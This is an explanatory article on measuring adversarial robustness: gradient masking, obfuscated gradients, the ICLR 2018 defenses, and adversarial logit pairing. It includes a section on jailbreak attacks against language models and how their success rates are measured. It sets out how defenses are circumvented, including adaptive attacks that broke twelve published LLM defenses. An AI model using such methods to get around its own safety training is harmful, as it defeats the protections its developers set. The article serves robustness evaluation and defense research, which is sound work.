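# Adversarial logit pairing, gradient masking and the robustness of losses on hidden states

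## Adversarial examples and how a defense is measured

Adversarial logit pairing trains image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make the model misclassify them. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that it gave the best accuracy under attack yet achieved on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Within months, other researchers ran the same kind of attack with better settings, and most of that accuracy disappeared. The training had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Some language model developers have since adopted a related idea, training with losses computed on a model's internal activations. The 2018 failure raises the question of whether their reported robustness will also disappear under stronger attacks.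 The answer depends largely on how attacks work and what a robustness figure measures.

### From input to prediction

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The input is a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel, and every layer turns the list it receives into a new one. In the notation of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, layer $l$ computes

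$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \sigma(z^{(l)}),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the input $x$, the weights $W$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $h^{(l)}$ between input and output are the network's hidden states, also known as representations or features. The last layer gives one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

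$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts "cat". Multiplying all three logits by ten does not change the prediction but raises the probability of "cat" above 0.9999, so a high probability does not show that the prediction is robust.

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise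 it.

### What the attacker may do

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation so that the correct label stays the same. If someone paints a dog over a photograph of a cat, "dog" becomes the right answer, so the altered picture is not an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input $x'$ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from the original $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$. The assumption is that changes this small never alter what the picture shows.

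The most common distance for images is the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Kannan and colleagues allowed at most 16/255 on ImageNet, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each color value in each pixel can move up or down by up to 16. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 such values, and the attacker can change all of them at once, each in its own direction. The permitted images form a box around the original, called the $L_\infty$ ball. The limit can't be arbitrarily large, because at half the scale an attacker can turn any picture into uniform gray, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

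Testing a model against small bounded changes is artificial. Kannan and colleagues chose this test because it suits benchmarks, and they expected real attackers to do other things. Carlini and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. But a model that passes may still fail against realistic changes, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

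The limit is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. The main division by knowledge is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker has neither, but definitions differ on what access remains. Under some, the attacker can send queries and see the scores. Kannan and colleagues forbid even queries, so the attacker must build adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target. A defense that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. Carlini and colleagues insist on assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

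An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. Untargeted attacks are in theory easier. On ImageNet they can also be rather meaningless, because the classes include many similar dog breeds that are easy to confuse. Kannan and colleagues therefore reported their ImageNet results for targeted attacks, which matters when comparing their figures with others.

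An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. If a defense is claimed to be robust to perturbations of up to 16/255, an attack that needs 32/255 does not refute that claim, though it may still show how useful the defense is in practice.

### Searching for adversarial examples

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

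$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, up or down, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the permitted set $x+S$. If a value that began at 100 is now 115 and the step takes it to 117, the projection returns it to 116. A targeted attack uses the target class as the label and subtracts the step to lower the target's loss.

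PGD climbs the loss in steps, and its settings determine how much of the loss surface it explores. Short steps follow the slope closely, but the attack can get stuck at a low local maximum or run out of steps before the loss rises much. Long steps cross the box quickly but may overshoot. Taking more steps gives the attack longer to climb. With the largest settings that Kannan and colleagues tried, ten steps of 2/255, a pixel value starting from its original position needs eight steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the box. Random restarts repeat the climb from different random points in the box, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does.

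For some networks, these settings don't matter very much. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it classified 93.2% of test images correctly under 40 steps of PGD from a single start, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, which suggested to them that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

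Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network whose training had penalized large logits. Its accuracy was 70.6% under an attack with the customary 40 short steps, 39.0% with 200 steps about twenty times as long, and 5.0% when 10,000 random restarts were added to the longer attack. The customary attack had therefore overstated the network's robustness. The network is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are of little use for finding them.

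### Adversarial training

A defender can run the same search during training. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximization searches for the permitted change $\delta$ to a training image that raises the loss the most, which is the same problem an attacker faces. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. The old perturbations are out of date once the weights change, so the search starts again with each new batch of images. This repeated search slows training, and Kannan and colleagues roughly estimate that training time grows in proportion to the number of attack steps.

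If the inner search were perfect, a very small value of the whole expression would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on those images. PGD only approximates this search, so a poor approximation can give a small value even when the network can still be fooled. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with a large perturbation limit, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that attack produces and had no robustness to PGD.

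Training against multi-step PGD has held up much better. One network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, had a reported accuracy of 47.04% under attack with a limit of 8/255. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, lowered this by only three points, to 44.04%, using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

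### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. A user of the model would rather know the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. An adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled on that input, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and Mosbach and colleagues point out that the bound may be arbitrarily loose.

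Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on 40 of them, so an evaluation with A alone reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B fools it on 35, all among the other 60. B is weaker on its own, leaving 65% accuracy, but a real attacker can try both. Together they succeed on 75 images, so reported robustness falls from 60% to 25%, even though the network has not changed. A third attack might succeed on some of the remaining images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image over all attacks, instead of averaging each attack over the dataset and reporting the lowest accuracy. Croce and Hein also count this way.

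A certificate is a proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer on a particular image. One method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it and computes the resulting ranges through each layer. If the correct class still has the highest logit in the worst case, the image is certified. The ranges become wider than necessary as they pass through the layers, so the method fails to certify some images that are in fact robust, and the certified share is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

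The two bounds together give a range for true robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a verified error of 7.02% at a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PGD produced an error of 6.05%. True robust accuracy on those test images is therefore at most 93.95%, and no attack within that limit can push it below 92.98%.

On harder data, guaranteed robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best certified network had a true robust accuracy between 33.06% and 34.58%, but it classified only about 46% of unaltered images correctly. The PGD-trained network that Croce and Hein tested had an accuracy of 87% on unaltered images and 44% under Croce and Hein's attacks, the latter with no guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a different method, *randomized smoothing*, which classifies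 many noisy copies of an input, takes the most frequent answer, and computes from its frequency a radius within which that answer cannot change. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, because the frequency is estimated from a sample. All these proofs apply to specific images and guarantee nothing about others. In 2018, as Mosbach and colleagues noted, the methods for proving useful lower bounds did not yet scale to ImageNet, so claims of robustness there, including those for adversarial logit pairing, rested only on upper bounds.

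### What changes with language models

A language model has a similar structure. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, and the last layer gives a logit for every token that might come next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who can observe the hidden states and compute the gradient of any internal value as well as of the output.

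Someone attacking a language model typically wants a harmful answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse, and a prompt written to get one is called a jailbreak. There is usually no perturbation limit, because the attacker can write any text. PGD cannot be applied to text directly, because no word lies 2/255 of the way from one word to another. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and generally prefer other search methods, including having people write prompts by hand. They broke twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one, most at success rates above 90%. The majority of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

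The reported figure is now an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack gets the behavior it seeks. Unlike robust accuracy, ASR is lower when the defense is better. It is also less definite, because "attempt" can mean several things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first had 392 tries at each harmful request and the second had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, the researchers sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests without any jailbreak technique.

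Then someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. This judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model, and it makes mistakes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected reading is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a true rate of 0.5. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 will report 0.60, and one with 0.76 and 0.16 will report 0.46, yet both are right 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to show that two equally safe models can appear to differ merely because the judge errs differently on their answers.

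For images, anyone can check an adversarial example against the label, so the upper bound on robustness is firm. When a fallible judge decides whether an attack succeeded, the attack may look more successful than it was, and the bound holds only to the extent that someone has verified the successes. Nasr and colleagues verified the successes of their attacks by hand.

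## Gradient masking and the forms it takes

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the attacker's limit but the model's gradients are of little use for finding them. Such a model looks more robust than it is. If no adversarial examples exist, an attack that finds none gives the correct result, whatever the gradients look like. If they exist and the gradients lead to them, PGD finds them and the measured robust accuracy is correctly low.

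### The origin of the term

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which training image is most similar, so an attack has no gradient to follow. But an attacker can build a smoothed version of the classifier and use it to compute adversarial examples, which often fool the original too.

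An attacker can also get around masked gradients by sending images to a model, recording the labels it returns and training a second network, the substitute, to reproduce them. The substitute has usable gradients even if the original has none. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a network trained partly on single-step adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 10% of the images when they computed larger changes of 0.3 directly on it, and 39% when they computed changes of that size on the substitute. The attack with less access should not do better if a network's own gradients are a good guide to which changes will cause errors.

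Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, defined gradient masking more broadly. The definition covers gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended the effect.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) addresses a narrower class of gradient masking. Iterative attacks such as PGD had by then become the standard test, and new defenses kept appearing that seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues attributed this apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, which they defined as gradient masking that defeats iterative attacks and follows from the design of the defense. They distinguished this from masking that a network acquires during training. Later authors use the term more loosely. For example, Mosbach and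 colleagues described their logit-penalized networks as a case of "masked or obfuscated gradients", although those networks contain no component that blocks a gradient.

### Three types of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense includes an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Every value between 0.6 and 0.7 gives the same row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues' technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the network unchanged in the forward direction but replaces the step function with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack.

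Thermometer encoding reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its developers' tests, which used an attack designed for it and a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced this to 0%. The developers also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. That is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the combined network had trained only against the weaker attack.

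Stochastic gradients come from defenses that add randomness at test time. One such defense resizes each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random size gets a perturbation that may fail at the next. The remedy is to optimize the average over the random transformations $t$, using the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

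The attacker draws several random transformations at each step and averages their gradients, a method known as Expectation over Transformation. The developers of random resizing had said that attacking many random choices at once was computationally impossible, and their strongest attack reduced the defended network's ImageNet accuracy to 32.8%. The averaged attack reduced it to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

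Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long computation before it classifies anything. The gradient of such a chain is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. PixelDefend uses a generative model, one trained to produce realistic images, to move each input toward a more probable image nearby, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its developers thought that nobody could usefully differentiate through this process. But the purified image $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so an attacker can treat the purification as if it did nothing:

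$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which is easy to compute. This form of BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, compared with the claimed 46%.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

These three defenses came from a larger case study, in which Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

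| Defense | Type of obfuscation | Data and limit | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet, 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
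| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar image from a generative model, was only partly broken. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real defense is imperfect and does not find them, so the team had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images. The attack's failure on the other 55% is weak evidence of robustness, because it depends on the defense's imperfection.

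Local intrinsic dimensionality belongs less clearly in the count. It is a measure for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers did not intend it as a defense. It failed against high-confidence adversarial examples that an attacker computed on the original classifier without knowing about the detector, so the failure is little evidence about whether the detector's gradients were usable.

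Both defenses without obfuscated gradients use adversarial training. One of them, cascade adversarial training, also penalizes differences between the logits of clean and adversarial images, much as adversarial logit pairing does. Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims, but they were modest. Its developers reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, where plain adversarial training keeps more than 70%.

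### Saturated probabilities

A model can also lose its gradients with no unusual component at all, through the softmax function. Take two classes, and let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The correct class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p)\,\nabla_x\,(z_{\text{other}} - z_{\text{correct}}).$$

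The second factor shows how each pixel affects the gap between the logits, which gives an attacker the direction they need. The first factor, $1-p$, is a single number that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. It falls from about 0.12 at a gap of 2 to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at a gap of 20.

Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart just below 1. The computer therefore rounds a probability of 0.999999998 to exactly 1, and $1-p$ becomes 0. This rounding starts at a logit gap of about 17. Software that computes the other class's probability directly can still keep the value $2 \times 10^{-9}$, because the smallest positive 32-bit number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. That probability rounds to 0 only at a gap of roughly 100. At gaps between these two values, the gradient still has the term for raising the wrong logit but not the one for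 lowering the correct logit.

Multiplying every logit by ten turns a gap of 2 between two logits into a gap of 20. This doesn't change the model's predictions, so every adversarial example remains one, but the gradient used by a previously successful attack may now be zero.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, worked largely in this way. It trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant, typically 100, and drops the division at test time. Training compensates for the division by making the logits larger. In the original evaluation on MNIST, raising the constant from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the total size of the logits averaged 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network, and that the gradients were almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic.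 Their own attacks succeeded on every image. Saturation may not be the whole explanation, because dividing the logits by 100 again made one older attack work but not another, the single-step fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.

To isolate the effect of scale, Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network trained by Atzmon and colleagues, divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits does not change the network's decisions, but rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In their full evaluation, the network had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied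 on the cross-entropy attack.

A classifier's probabilities can saturate even without a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one small convolutional network, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles in the test, and the network's average confidence was 1.0 to four decimal places. The task was so easy that ordinary training had saturated the probabilities.

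The repair is to attack a quantity that does not saturate. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the difference between logits instead of probabilities. Croce and Hein divide that difference by another one:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Any common scale cancels out. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept the cross-entropy loss but rescaled each image's logits so that the gap between the top two had a fixed value, chosen to minimize rounding error. They report stronger attacks than with the DLR loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

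### Gradients that lead nowhere useful

PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients don't shorten its steps unless rounding has turned the entries into exact zeros. If its steps were proportional to the gradient, a step at a gap of 20 would be about 58 million times shorter than one at a gap of 2.

Using the gradient's sign doesn't help if the gradient points the wrong way, because PGD then takes a full step in a bad direction. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in an ImageNet network trained against a single-step attack. The network's gradients were larger than those of an ordinary network, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10, but they were a poor guide to the direction found by a many-step attack. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarity between the one-step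 and many-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

Training against a single-step attack can cause gradient masking because the training objective does not distinguish between a robust network and one whose loss curves so sharply around each image that the single step produces a harmless perturbation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained against single steps of 16/255. It classified 71% of unaltered images correctly and 88.5% of the images altered by that attack, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. Under PGD, the network's accuracy was 0%.

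PGD succeeds there because it computes a new gradient after every step, which gets it past the curved region near the image. A loss surface with many local maxima throughout the permitted box is harder for PGD. Each run stops at a nearby local maximum, where the loss may be too low for the network to misclassify the image. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have more. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 random points around single images, on a network trained with a form of logit pairing. For some images, PGD reached a high enough loss only from a good starting point.

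The gradients of such a network correctly give the slope at each point. Rescaling the logits does not help an attack. With two classes, the cross-entropy rises whenever the logit gap shrinks and falls whenever it grows, so the peaks stay in the same places at any scale. Longer steps and more restarts can help.

### Telling masking apart from other causes

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, offer a way to make the definition quantitative. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss under the worst permitted change to each input, and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ its average loss under a particular attack $f$. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

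$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f).$$

If the loss counts errors, a model with 60% accuracy under some attack and a true robust accuracy of 10% has an obscurity of 50 percentage points to that attack. Nobody can compute $L(\theta)$ exactly for a large network, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. Gomes argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, and the same is true of obscurity. In Gomes's tests, a published defense called adversarial interpolation had an accuracy of 73.5% under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack. It had masked gradients but apparently also some real robustness.

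True robustness means that the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, has moved farther from the image. In a masked model, the boundary may be as close as before, but the gradient doesn't point toward it. Gomes followed the gradient away from the images and plotted the loss, which rose slowly for robust networks but for masked networks rose sharply close to the image and then fell quickly.

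An attack may also take longer without any masking. A larger network takes longer to compute each gradient, but its gradients can be just as useful. Athalye and colleagues say that if an attack takes one second on one defense and ten seconds on another, and the two are otherwise equally robust, the extra time does not make the second defense more robust. They consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations.

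Finally, a defense can look strong because its evaluators never attacked it. Some defenses process the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and evaluators often compute adversarial examples on the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues report a model that lost almost no accuracy under such an attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. This kind of evaluation does not use the defended model's gradients, so it cannot show whether they are masked. It also does not include an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense.

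### A model that takes 10,000 restarts to fool

The MNIST network with a penalty on large logits is a borderline case of gradient masking. Its accuracy fell from 39.0% to 5.0% when Mosbach and colleagues added 10,000 restarts to the attack. At 200 steps per run, the attack may need two million gradient computations for one image. Someone could argue that the gradients were usable, since ordinary PGD eventually succeeded, and that the network had only increased the computation the attack needed.

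The first condition of the definition holds, because adversarial examples exist for this network. The second holds only in part, because the gradients are useful from a few starting points. Suppose that one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial example. A single run then has a 0.1% chance of finding one, a hundred runs have about a 10% chance, and 10,000 runs are almost certain to succeed. The difficulty is not limited to attacks that use gradients. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points, and a single run left 54.1% accuracy.

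Obscurity describes the case better than a yes-or-no definition. The network's obscurity is at least 34 percentage points to a single long run of PGD and at most 5 to the attack with 10,000 restarts. The same additional restarts lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 92.7% to 88.0%, so a large search does not make accuracy collapse in every model.

The network can reasonably be counted as masked. Its threat model doesn't limit computation, so 39.0% was the wrong figure for its robustness, and the error came from the shape of the loss surface. The computation required to attack the network is also poor protection. One fairly simple attack used ten thousand restarts, and a better attack might need far fewer.

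## Adversarial logit pairing: the loss, the claims and the re-evaluations

Mosbach and colleagues used a method called logit squeezing to train the MNIST network that took 10,000 restarts to fool. Logit squeezing is one of three methods that Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018, along with clean logit pairing and adversarial logit pairing (ALP). Each adds a penalty on the logits to the usual training loss. Only ALP uses adversarial images during training, and the claim of record accuracy on ImageNet was for ALP alone.

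### The pairing loss

ALP builds on adversarial training with mixed batches, in which half the images are clean and half are adversarial copies of them. Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images alone, but Kannan and colleagues got better results from the mixture. For a batch of $m$ clean images $x^{(i)}$ and their adversarial copies $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, the ALP loss is

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\| f(x^{(i)};\theta) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)};\theta)\right\|^2 .$$

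The term $J$ is the cross-entropy on the whole batch, so it pushes the network to give the correct label to both the clean image and its copy. The function $f$ gives the vector of logits, and the sum measures how far apart the two vectors in each pair are. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights this penalty. Kannan and colleagues set it to 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where values above 2 brought no benefit.

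Kannan and colleagues argued that the pairing penalty gives the network information that adversarial training leaves out. Suppose an attack alters a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog. Adversarial training teaches the network that the altered picture shows a cat, but not that it is nearly identical to one particular cat picture and less similar to all the others. They hypothesized that ALP worked because this extra information led to "better internal representations of the data", with logits that depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, rather than on whatever the attack had added. The loss constrains only the last layer's output, and they suggested pairing intermediate features as a later step.

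"Adversarial Logit Pairing" also reports trying a penalty on the probabilities instead of the logits, borrowed from a method for learning from unlabeled images. It helped on MNIST, but less than ALP did. One explanation the paper considers is that a penalty on probabilities can lose its gradient when the probabilities saturate. Another is that adding the same number to every logit of an image leaves its probabilities unchanged but changes the distance between its logits and those of the paired image, so ALP constrains the network slightly more.

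### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to random pairs of clean images. The two images usually belong to different classes, so on MNIST the penalty may pull the logits of a 3 toward those of a 7. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control, to separate the effect of ALP's penalty from the effect of matching each image with its own adversarial copy. To their surprise, the control did well. On SVHN it kept 39.1% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training.

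Kannan et al. suspected that the clean logit pairing penalty worked by keeping the logits small, which would stop the network from becoming overconfident. They tested this with logit squeezing, which penalizes the size of each image's logits without pairing images. On MNIST, logit squeezing did slightly better than clean logit pairing and kept 86.4% accuracy under the usual 40-step attack, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

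Both variants need almost no computation beyond ordinary training, and Kannan and colleagues hoped they would lead to defenses with essentially no overhead. Part of the effect came from the random noise that both methods add to the training images. On MNIST, the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly 0% to about 25%.

In hindsight, the control's success looks like a warning, because a penalty that used no adversarial images and paired unrelated pictures had apparently produced most of the robustness of adversarial training. Overconfidence might have been a large part of the problem, or the attack might have been too weak to show whether the model was robust.

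### How the penalty can fall without robustness

Suppose a two-class network assigns logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" to a picture of a cat, but 1 and 3 to the adversarial copy, so it misclassifies the copy. The squared distance between the two vectors is $(4-1)^2 + (1-3)^2 = 13$. Training could lower this to 1 by moving the copy's logits to 3 and 1, which would also correct the mistake. But dividing every logit by ten lowers the distance further, to 0.13. The copy's logits are then 0.1 and 0.3, and the network still classifies it as a dog.

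The cross-entropy only partly prevents this shortcut. The table gives each term for the three cases, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Clean and adversarial logits | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, adversarial | Squared distance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) and (1, 3) | 0.05 | 2.13 | 13 | 8.68 |
| (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 1.42 |
| (4, 1) and (3, 1) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.68 |

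Shrinking the logits makes the network less confident about the clean image, which raises the cross-entropy there from 0.05 to 0.55. On the misclassified copy, the cross-entropy falls from 2.13 to 0.80, because the loss for a wrong answer is lower when the network is less confident in it. The cross-entropy therefore penalizes shrinking only on images that the network classifies correctly. The robust solution still has the lowest total loss, so training should arrive at it if it can. If it can't, shrinking the logits still removes more than four fifths of the original loss without correcting the misclassification.

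If the cross-entropy covers only the clean image, the totals become 6.55, 0.62 and 0.55, and the shortcut's total is almost as low as the robust solution's. At least one of the networks that Kannan and colleagues released was trained with this version of the loss.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, worked out the general case. If $a$ is the vector of clean logits and $b$ the vector of adversarial ones, the penalty expands to

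$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b + \|b\|^2 .$$

In the example this is $17 - 14 + 10 = 13$. The outer terms penalize the size of the logits, just as logit squeezing does, and only the middle term rewards similarity. Multiplying all logits by a common scale $\gamma$ multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$, so as long as the two vectors differ, the penalty pushes the scale toward zero, where the penalty vanishes. Summers and Dinneen note that the cross-entropy partly counteracts this, because it can be small only if the logits of different classes differ.

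They also looked at how the penalty affects the logits of each image. On the adversarial copy, it raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong one, but the cross-entropy already does that and is typically about ten times as large. The penalty's distinct effect is on the clean image, where it lowers the correct logit and raises the others. In the example, it pulls the clean "cat" logit down from 4 and the "dog" logit up from 1.

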